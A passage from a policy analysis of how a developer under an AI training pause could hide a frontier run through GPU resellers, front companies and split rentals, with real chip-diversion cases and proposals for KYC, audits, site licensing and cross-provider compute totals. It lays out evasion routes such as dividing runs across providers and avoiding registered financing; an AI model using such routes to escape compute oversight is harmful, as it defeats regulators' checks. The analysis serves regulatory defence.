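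viabandwidth also found that only 157 of the 588 ran their own network, and concluded that the rest sold capacity located elsewhere. That goes too far, since a company can own its servers and use another firm's internet addresses. About half of the 431 companies in question own their infrastructure by the directory's own count. Still, a customer often can't tell from a provider's website whose machines it is renting, and a regulator couldn't either.

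#### Who could host a frontier run

CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller clouds, had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also says a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At 700 watts per H100, CoreWeave's capacity could therefore power about 600,000 H100s, though not all in one place.

In March 2025, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) described CoreWeave as the only company outside the largest clouds with experience of reliably running more than 10,000 H100s in a cluster. More companies have gained that experience since then. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $35 billion would pay for about 270,000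 chips for five years.

Probably only ten or twenty companies, including the largest clouds, could now host a hidden frontier training run. A regulator could know each of them, and any of them would notice a new customer asking for tens of thousands of chips.

Many more providers could host smaller experiments. A thousand chips running for 90 days, at the speeds assumed earlier, perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below the thresholds in the US proposals, but a paused developer could use such a run to test a training method or improve part of an existing model. The directory lists 339 companies offering H100s, though it doesn't show how many chips each one has.

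The developer also would not have to look for capacity in its competitors' clusters. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading labs did not use most of the world's AI computing power, and estimated that the total had tripled during 2025.

The GPU rental market is concentrated enough that a KYC rule could cover most rented GPUs without involving hundreds of small firms. The 84 providers that Nanos and colleagues rated in 2025 accounted for about 95 percent of the market by volume. Small firms exempt from the rule could still matter, because the last few percent of such a large market would include plenty of chips for experiments.

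Some AI developers are becoming important suppliers of computing power. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the market researcher Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer under a pause also rented out computing power, it could be responsible for checking customers it had set up itself, so an outside body would need to check those accounts.

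### Why smaller providers may check less

#### Cost and delay

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, while Commerce had assumed $39. The expense is a reason to exempt customers who rent a few GPUs, but it is a weak reason for not checking Larkmere, since even $4,500 is very little compared with a $65 million cluster rental.

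Delay is more expensive. The same survey found that reviews took between 31 and 210 days. At $3 per chip-hour, a provider with 10,000 idle GPUs loses $720,000 a day, or about $22 million over 31 days. The longest reviews would take more than twice as long as a 90-day training run. Providers can avoid some of the delay by starting the review while they negotiate the contract or install the machines, but a provider with idle servers will be tempted to give the customer access before the review is finished.

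#### Debt and dependence on large customers

Smaller clouds often can't afford empty servers. They have to build and equip each site long before it earns anything, and they borrow most of the money. Gibson reports that, according to the research firm GlobalData, these companies spend far more cash than they generate, and their net debt rose sharply in 2026. Their lenders rely on long contracts with large customers, so losing one customer could endanger the company.

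Dependence on large customers gives a provider reason not to ask questions when one of them, or a company that seems to be acting for one, wants more GPUs. But it also makes secrecy riskier. Nscale and Lambda are preparing to sell shares to the public, so lawyers, auditors and investors will examine their main contracts more closely than they would a small private reseller's. Such a provider has a lot to lose if it turns out to have helped a developer break a pause.

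#### Staff and technical competence

Most of i2Coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses. The group told Commerce that providers could not monitor customers' workloads and probably lacked staff who could judge whether a model met the technical criteria for reporting. The group has an interest in making the duties sound impractical. Providers do monitor power use, network throughput and GPU health to keep clusters running. But a small provider may well lack someone to interpret the readings for a regulator or trace a customer's owners.

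SemiAnalysis's security tests suggest that some providers neglect basic precautions. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. Some of the faults they found had been publicly known for more than three years, and some let one customer see information about others, including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. The providers fixed the problems within the 90 days the testers allowed.

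These were tests of computer security, and a provider could fail them while checking its customers carefully. But KYC rules would require a small provider that can't keep its customers' data apart to also store their passports, bank details and ownership records.

#### What is known about actual checks

There seems to be no public audit of customer checks at GPU clouds comparable to the experiments with banks and company-formation firms, so the available evidence on how providers take on customers is indirect. To test Nvidia's DGX Cloud in 2025, SemiAnalysis's reviewers had to attend an introductory call and a strategy call in separate weeks, whereas Nvidia's Brev website was open to the public. Sales calls let a provider ask who the customer is and what it wants, although they aren't identity checks.

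The criteria that SemiAnalysis sent to providers include ease of joining the service and outside certification of the provider's security, but nothing about verifying customers. Providers compete for a good rating, and Nanos and colleagues describe how some rushed to install new software before the tests. Providers currently have no similar incentive to improve identity checks.

The case against extra rules is that, as the trade group points out, providers already work to prevent fraud and abuse. These efforts probably catch many stolen cards and hacked accounts, but they are less relevant to Larkmere, which pays its bills and doesn't attack anyone.

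### What happened when banks relied on other banks

Banks have a similar problem when they handle payments for each other. A small foreign bank that can't make dollar payments itself opens an account with a larger bank, called its correspondent, and sends its customers' payments through that account. The correspondent has to rely largely on the foreign bank to vet those customers. If the foreign bank offers the same service to a third bank, there may be two banks between the correspondent and the person sending the money.

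The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 banned American banks from keeping accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. It required American banks to investigate the foreign banks they served and, in higher-risk cases, to find out whether those banks served other banks. It also let US officials demand a foreign bank's records about its American account. If the foreign bank refuses, officials can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days.

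International standards also now require payment messages to identify both the sender and the recipient all the way along the chain. Some banks had used a type of message that left these names out, so in 2009 the payment network SWIFT introduced a version that had room for them. This lets a correspondent bank screen individual payments from people it has never met. Corran gets no comparable information from Tessel, which sends it only a single order for 10,000 GPUs.

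The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, said in 2016 that correspondent banks did not have to run full checks on every customer of the banks they served, but it expected them to ask about payments that looked unusual. The task force was responding partly to banks that had closed accounts to avoid the risk. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. As a result, poorer countries and small banks found it harder to make international payments.

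A suspicious reseller that loses one GPU provider could also turn to another. Closing a bank account does little, for the same reason, if another bank takes over. About €200 billion passed through the accounts of non-resident customers at Danske Bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. JPMorgan stopped handling the branch's dollar payments in 2013, but other banks continued to do so for two more years.

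### Possible remedies

#### Passing duties down by contract

Corran could require Tessel to identify its customers and to put the same requirement in its own contracts. The 2024 draft relied on this method for foreign resellers. The method is cheap and can bind companies in countries where the US government has no direct authority. But Corran would have to take Tessel's word for the results, and Tessel would resist handing over its customer list.

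A regulator could avoid this objection by collecting the names itself. Tessel would file Larkmere's details with the regulator and give Corran a receipt. Corran could not switch on a large cluster without the receipt, so it would know that someone had identified the user, but not who the user was. Few rentals are this large, so a separate filing for each would be manageable.

#### Audits

An auditor could compare the chip-hours Corran sold to Tessel with those Tessel sold to its customers. If Tessel rented 10,000 GPUs but had customer files for only 4,000, it would have to explain who was using the other 6,000. This comparison doesn't require access to anyone's code or data.

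It would find missing customers but not false ones, because Tessel's figures would still balance if it had recorded Larkmere as the user. Auditors would therefore also need to examine a sample of large customers in depth. The industry already pays for outside security certificates because large customers expect them, so established providers would be used to regular audits.

#### Liability for the upstream provider

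Corran might avoid asking Tessel questions if it were liable only for what it knew. But if it were liable for everything Tessel's customers did, it might stop dealing with resellers, as some banks did with their riskier clients. Small companies and researchers would then lose a source of cheaper GPUs, and the largest clouds would gain market share.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted clear legal protection for providers that follow the rules, and asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about AI training. Relying entirely on those statements would make the rules easy for Larkmere to evade. A better compromise might be to protect Corran if it could get a signed statement and the user's identity from Tessel within a few days, and had not ignored warning signs such as a sudden change in who was using the cluster.

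#### Duties on chip sellers

Chip sellers have great influence over smaller clouds, which depend on them for hardware and sometimes for financial support. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China makes some use of this influence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the final recipient must follow "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

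Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that control over a chip's first sale gives no oversight of later transfers. Sellers could still aid a pause by reporting who buys large numbers of chips. This would help with colocation, where the purchase may be the only transaction that reveals Larkmere.

#### Licensing data centres

A licence for the site would cover the landlord, the chip owner and everyone who rents from them. The US has a limited precedent in the Data Center Validated End User programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in 2024. It lets exporters send chips and other controlled equipment to data centres the government has pre-approved, without a separate licence for each shipment.

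That programme is voluntary and concerns exports, so a pause would need a new law to license sites in the United States. The law could apply to sites that use more than a set amount of electrical power, which is hard to hide and doesn't depend on who owns the chips. The 10,000 H100s in Corran's building would need about 14 megawatts. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data-centre sites worldwide, but a threshold could exempt those too small for serious training, though it would also exempt sites where a developer could run smaller experiments.

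The site's licence would require it to list the user of every large block of chips, including users who came through a reseller. Inspectors could visit and compare the list with the machines and access records. Tessel could no longer keep Larkmere's name from the government. Larkmere could still lie about its client, but the inspectors would have the network records from Corran and the payment details from Tessel, and could ask why the engineers using Larkmere's GPUs worked for someone else.

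## Documented cases of companies standing between AI chips and their real users

Larkmere and Tessel are invented, but real companies have acted as intermediaries between AI chips and the people using them. The best-documented cases concern Chinese access to American chips, and none involves a developer evading a pause. In these cases, one buyer signed a plea agreement, other companies are under investigation, and some rented chips in ways that broke no rule at the time.

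### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that acquires Nvidia chips and rents out computing power, partly through a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group. According to Thairath Online, the group sold it five months after the US introduced its chip controls, to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) dates the change of owner and name to March 2023. In November 2023, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner.

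The Chinese technology company Alibaba is the customer most often linked to Megaspeed. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and some of the largest involved Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. But the documents did not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese firms had used it remotely, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

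Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half were Blackwells, the generation after the H100. The internal records add up to $13.3 billion, but they mix equipment orders with customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the total could include both a deposit and the servers it paid for. About $300 million of it came from agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

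One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, which alone are on the scale of a frontier training cluster. At about $3.4 million each, the systems were probably racks of 72 chips, or roughly 44,000 chips in all.

#### Was it legal?

Renting out chips located abroad to Chinese companies was generally legal until the 2026 remote-access rule. Megaspeed could still have broken the law by sending restricted chips on to China without a licence or, from November 2023, by buying them without one if its ultimate parent was really Chinese. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

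No authority has publicly established either violation. Senator Tom Cotton called the case "diversion" in an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary (Office of Senator Cotton (2025)). Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing only a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce did not assert in the listing that any diversion took place. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but no charges were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

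Evidence about chips inside China is suggestive but incomplete. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes two Chinese firms that installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, but this doesn't establish that the chips came through Megaspeed. Reuters found nothing in the internal records showing that hardware reached China. Malaysia's trade ministry has been working with customs officials to find out whether anyone re-exported the companies' chips, and said it had never cleared either Megaspeed or Speedmatrix (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)).

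Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It hired an American law firm in November 2026 to count its GPUs and review its compliance. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

#### How it came to light

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say their own "proactive monitoring" for possible chip diversion led Commerce to open an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, but they don't explain what the monitoring found. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang.

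The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* made the inquiry public that October, drawing on more than half a dozen officials and other people familiar with the companies. The Entity List decision came 13 months later, three years and eight months after Megaspeed took its current name. Once investigators went to Nvidia, they took only about a month to get from the records request to the inspection, but the investigation had been open since the previous year. A 90-day training run could easily have been completed in any of the longer gaps between these events.

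Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from the data-centre company DayOne, enough for about 13,000 H100s if half the power went to the chips. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne told its lenders in late November 2026 that it was ending the contracts. Speedmatrix was already on a US blacklist by then. A data-centre company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital had also removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, which relies on the earlier New York Times investigation.

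#### What a customer check would have shown

A provider or landlord that only checked names against US government lists would have found nothing before 23 November 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before that date, and the agents had already visited. Officials sometimes have good reasons to keep an investigation quiet, but a rule that provides for a pause could let them warn the few large providers confidentially.

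The company registry would have been more useful. It records Megaspeed's former name and changes of owner, which might have prompted questions about why a former gaming subsidiary was spending billions on chips. It also lists the same Singaporean as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Huang stopped being a director in November 2023, but the US agencies identify her as the chief executive whom their agents interviewed in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. A chief executive can lawfully run a company without being a director, so the provider would have needed to ask who ran the business.

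An address check would also have raised doubts from April 2026, when Swiftdata moved its registered office to a unit where reporters found an interior design firm. According to Free Malaysia Today, Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation. That leaves little time to investigate an owner in the British Virgin Islands.

Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found corporate records showing that Speedmatrix had pledged computing equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 as security for a debt. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. A landlord that found this pledge would have learned that an Alibaba company had a financial interest in its tenant's equipment, even though Alibaba was not in the tenant's chain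 of owners.

In May 2026, the investment firm Culper Research alleged that Alibaba might have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its allegation calls for some caution, but anyone can check the pledge independently.

Even a landlord that discovered all this would have had no clear duty to act, because Alibaba could lawfully rent computing power in Malaysia at the time and paying a deposit for it was normal business. Identifying a client may change nothing if providers can lawfully serve that client.

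### Two Californian companies with Chinese owners

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two American Nvidia customers as Chinese-owned. One, RiCloud AI, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings of Shenzhen. The other, Aivres, makes servers and belongs to the Chinese company Inspur. It dropped the Inspur name after the US blacklisted Chinese companies in the Inspur group in March 2023, according to *CBS* (2026), a summary of the findings in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

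The reports reveal more about who used Aivres's servers than about who used RiCloud's chips. Aivres exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients included Megaspeed and another Malaysian cloud company, Aolani, both of which provided AI cloud services to Alibaba. CBS News suggested that RiCloud's ownership could give China access to advanced chips, but it did not report finding a Chinese user.

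US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of breaking any rule. Aivres itself was not on the Entity List and held Nvidia's highest partner status. A sale from one Californian company to another is not an export, although Aivres still had to comply with export controls when it shipped servers abroad. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

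Journalists brought both companies' ownership to wide attention more than three and a half years after the Inspur blacklisting, but Aivres's connection to Inspur was already public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. That stake would be too small to trigger the suspended 50 percent affiliates rule, but it could still give Inspur considerable influence, particularly if the other owners were its allies.

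A basic ownership check would therefore have found the Chinese connections, and a search for former company names would have led from Aivres to Inspur. Nvidia told Reuters that its policy was to follow the government's lists of sanctioned companies and prohibited users, which allowed it to keep supplying Aivres as long as Aivres stayed off the lists.

### INF Tech's chips in Indonesia

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Its intermediary was Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, a large Indonesian telecoms operator rather than a shell company. The server maker Aivres bought Nvidia's chips, built them into servers and sold Indosat 32 racks containing around 2,300 Blackwell chips for about $100 million. Indosat reportedly bought them only after securing INF Tech as a customer.

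Lawyers cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* said the arrangement was legal. The US restricted sales of these chips to China, but INF Tech was using them remotely and Indosat operated them in Jakarta. Some headlines about the case obscured this by describing the chips themselves as having reached China. The rental would now need a licence because it is well above the threshold in the 2026 remote-access rule.

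The Wall Street Journal uncovered the chain by tracing the servers from California to Jakarta and talking to people who knew about the deal. No authority had to prove a hidden relationship, and the published accounts don't describe INF Tech as pretending to be somebody else.

A customer check would have confirmed what Indosat already knew. Asking what the rental was for, as Egan and Heim propose, might have added useful information, since finance and health care are less alarming uses than military research. But a provider would have needed to look at how INF Tech was using the chips to know whether the answer was complete.

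### Rentals that nobody had to hide

INF Tech's rental was much smaller than Alibaba's. Reuters reported that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other suppliers about $4.2 billion up front to rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Some of the agreements in Megaspeed's records run through 2028.

Giving Chinese customers remote access to GPUs was an established business, and Megaspeed was one of many smaller clouds in the region doing it. In early November 2026, before the new US rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes providers scrambling to respond. The limit suggests that Chinese customers were common and that providers knew who they were.

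Companies that rented chips legally might still have preferred privacy for commercial or political reasons. Alibaba contracted through Apex, a Singapore subsidiary, but the connection was hardly disguised. Apex's registered address was in a building leased by Alibaba and Lazada, Alibaba's Southeast Asian shopping company. A provider could have quickly connected Apex to Alibaba by looking up its address and owner.

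A revenue limit of this kind is also a crude substitute for knowing individual customers. A provider could comply while earning 49 percent of its revenue from a single Chinese developer. A limit on revenue from paused developers would likewise do little to stop a large provider from hosting one secret training run, which might account for only a few percent of its sales.

### When the buyer lied

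In the clearest example of a failed customer check, a man named Hsu, using a company called Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million. The Wire China takes these details from his plea agreement, so they are better established than most of what is known about Megaspeed. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". The court documents contain no indication that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

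In some ways, Hao Global resembles Larkmere more closely than Megaspeed does, because the seller, Lenovo, dealt with an American company and had no export to check. Lenovo evidently checked its buyers, since this one had to supply false papers, which later became evidence against him. Lenovo learned of the deception too late to prevent the sale, whereas a cloud provider could still have cut off access.

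Other smuggling cases also started with purchases. US prosecutors have alleged that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with an unnamed Southeast Asian company and a changing group of brokers to send servers to China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, identifies the company as a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI programme. Those people said the servers were worth billions of dollars and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. These remain allegations.

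After an anonymous tip, Singapore's authorities investigated possible fraud in shipments of servers containing Nvidia chips. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the government had opened the investigation without a request from another country. Separately, Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Such a check can show whether chips are missing, but not who is using the remaining ones remotely.

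### How the cases came to light

None of these cases is publicly known to have begun with a provider's or seller's customer check.

| Case | Bought or rented | Reported scale | Legal position | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Bought, then rented out | About 136,000 chips, at least $4.6 billion | Criminal investigation; no public charges as of 1 December 2026 | Commerce Department monitoring, then journalists |
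| RiCloud AI and Aivres | Bought | About $3 billion in exports by Aivres | No accusation against RiCloud; Aivres not on the Entity List | Journalists |
| INF Tech through Indosat | Rented | About 2,300 chips, $100 million | Legal at the time, according to lawyers | Journalists |
| Hao Global | Bought | More than 7,000 chips agreed, $160 million | Plea agreement | Criminal case |
| Super Micro and the Thai company | Bought | Billions of dollars | Allegations | Criminal case; journalists named the company |
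| Singapore servers | Bought | Not comparable | Fraud investigation | Anonymous tip |

Government monitoring first uncovered one of the six cases, and an anonymous tip uncovered another. Journalists exposed two more, and the other two became public through criminal cases. The tip could have come from an employee, a rival or someone who had seen a failed check. Shipping, customs and company records helped with several cases but rarely settled them. Reporters and investigators also needed people willing to talk.

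The lack of documented cases caught by customer checks is weaker evidence against the checks than it appears. If a careful provider turns away a suspicious customer, neither has much reason to tell a newspaper. In most cases that become public, the provider either missed the problem or noticed something that was legal. To find out how often checks work, a regulator would need records of refused customers as well as known failures, or undercover tests like those Findley and colleagues ran on banks.

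We also can't tell from six cases how many arrangements stayed hidden. Six discoveries would imply one or two undiscovered arrangements if investigators and journalists find 80 percent of them, but about 54 if they find 10 percent. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese university purchases over six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. It says these figures "almost certainly understate" the total. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, far more than C4ADS could trace through public documents.

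### What applies to a paused developer

A secret training run in the United States would leave fewer of the clues that exposed these companies. Reporters could estimate Megaspeed's imports without access to its accounts because imported chips pass through customs. If Larkmere rents machines already installed in Virginia, no new shipment connects the chips to Larkmere or its client. Investigators would have to rely on billing records, network logs, bank transfers and witnesses, and most of this evidence is not public.

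People looking for diverted chips know to search for Chinese parent companies, former Chinese names and money from Chinese companies, but none of that would lead them to Larkmere. An investigator enforcing a pause would instead need to start with the paused developers, then look at the companies they pay and the places where their former engineers now work.

Megaspeed's internal records contain orders, deposits and loans worth billions, but Reuters could not tell from them who had used the computing power. A regulator that collected only a reseller's contracts might have the same problem. It would also need records of who logged in and from where, which the reseller may not have if someone else runs the machines.

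The pledge to Apex suggests that registered claims on equipment are another place to look for a front company's real client. A client that advances billions of dollars to a little-known company will usually want protection in case that company fails. Registering a claim on the equipment provides it, but can create a public record. A paused developer could avoid this by advancing the money without registering a claim, and for a $65 million rental it might pay in monthly instalments. Hiding the finance for a cluster of 44,000 chips would be harder, especially if lenders were involved.

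The legal rentals are weak evidence of how well a developer could hide. INF Tech and Alibaba were fairly easy to identify because they had no legal reason to stay unknown, whereas a paused developer would plan for secrecy from the start. The 2026 remote-access rule has given some Chinese renters a similar reason to hide. If they keep renting large clusters in Southeast Asia without licences, whether data centres catch them will be better evidence of how well customer checks work than any case so far.

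## Adding up compute across accounts and providers

Even a provider that checks Larkmere perfectly learns only what Larkmere rents from it. If a rule applies to training runs above a certain size, someone has to know the whole run's size, and the run may draw on several accounts, companies and data centres. Rentals within the United States leave no customs records, so a regulator would have to calculate the total from the providers' records.

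### How many chips, and how many records

The size of a run depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that 40 percent of the peak goes into useful work, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both Order 14110 and SB 1047, would therefore need about 32,500 H100s to finish in that time.

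If the run could last a year, about 8,000 GPUs would be enough. A regulator therefore has to add up rentals over time as well as across providers. However, a year-long run is of little use to a developer hoping for a few months' lead.

Estimates of peak speed and utilisation can be wrong. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so with 8-bit numbers the run would need only about 16,000 chips. If utilisation were 30 percent instead of 40, the original 32,500 chips would complete only three quarters of the run. Even a careful provider could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It would be safer for providers to report chip-hours for each type of chip and let the regulator convert them all the same way.

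TPP avoids part of this problem. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits each operation uses, so an H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The 12 million TPP in the 2026 remote-access rule equals about 760 H100s. About 43 records of that size would make up the whole run.

| Rental for 90 days | H100s | Training compute | Cost at $2.95 per chip-hour |
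|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | 760 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.8 million |
| Larkmere's cluster | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $64 million |
| Run at the 10²⁶ threshold | 32,500 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $207 million |

With 30 of the 43 records, the regulator would see 70 percent of the run, easily enough to justify asking questions. Recognising that the records belong together is harder. If several front companies each rent a share and truthfully name different owners, a search by owner finds several medium-sized customers and no large one. To add up the compute, the regulator therefore has to find the client behind each company.

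A total can also be too high. If Corran reports renting 10,000 GPUs to Tessel and Tessel reports renting the same GPUs to Larkmere, a register that counts both reports shows 20,000. If one investment fund backs ten unrelated start-ups that rent 3,000 GPUs each, grouping them by source of money makes them look almost exactly like a single run at the threshold.

### The rental bill

The 32,500 chips would run for about 70 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, which gives the $207 million in the table. The price varies with the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of transactions at smaller clouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices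 the run would cost between $192 million and $248 million.

Newer chips would not lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, so about 14,300 would be enough, but renting them at November's price of $9.52 per GPU-hour would cost about $294 million.

A customer might also have to pay for more time than it needs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, a one-year contract for 32,500 chips would cost about $670 million.

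These sums are much easier to notice at a front company than at a frontier lab. The $207 million is 26 times Larkmere's annual revenue, but only 0.6 percent of what Anthropic committed to a single supplier, Lambda, in 2026. An auditor looking only at a large developer's total compute spending could miss it, while Larkmere's bank would very likely notice it. If the developer had divided the work among many companies, their banks might not notice, because a payment of $4.8 million is unremarkable for a software firm.

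### Can one run use several sites?

In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, so developers put them close together on a fast network. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites exchange a condensed version of what has changed. If this works well enough, separate clusters can take part in one training run over much slower connections.

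Training over ordinary internet connections works for models far below the frontier. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (learned numbers) trained this way, with participants who could join and leave as they liked. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the Covenant run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, or about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

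Google's experiments are closer to what a well-funded company could do. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers divided the chips into eight groups that trained semi-independently. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion parameters, matched conventionally trained ones on standard tests, and training them required about a hundredth of the network capacity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

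Splitting a training run across sites may make it less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one. On the same trend, 43 sites would need about twice as much compute, which would also cost twice as much. Google's results suggest a smaller loss, at least with eight groups, but nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale.

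At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. The computing power behind such projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted they would do so this decade, mainly because networks of volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It expected the technical problems to be solvable.

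That offers little reassurance about a paused developer, which has money and can rent large clusters with good network connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. A run across three or four rented clusters would depart much less from current practice than one across thousands of home computers.

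Such a run would still be visible to a regulator with the right records. If it used four clusters, each would have about 8,000 H100s, more than ten times the 12 million TPP level. Dividing the work further would make each part harder to notice, but it would probably waste more compute and require more contracts and more people who could reveal the run. This protection may weaken as distributed training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

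### What a correct total misses

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, compute thresholds rest on two assumptions: that advanced models require large, monitored clusters, and that models that developers can train below the threshold aren't dangerous. Adding up compute more accurately across accounts and providers helps only with the first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't prove that the limit was right.

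The most obvious gap is that smaller runs fall below the threshold. Larkmere's 90-day run would be less than a third of the threshold but would exceed the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI associates with GPT-4 and other models of its generation. A developer could also run a hundred experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, which together would equal one run at the threshold, but a rule that applies to each model separately would not cover them. Counting all of a customer's compute would cover these experiments, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless work.

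Whether that matters depends on what the developer promised. If it promised not to train a larger model, small experiments may be allowed. Its researchers can still learn from them how to train the next model more cheaply, which would give the developer an advantage when the pause ended.

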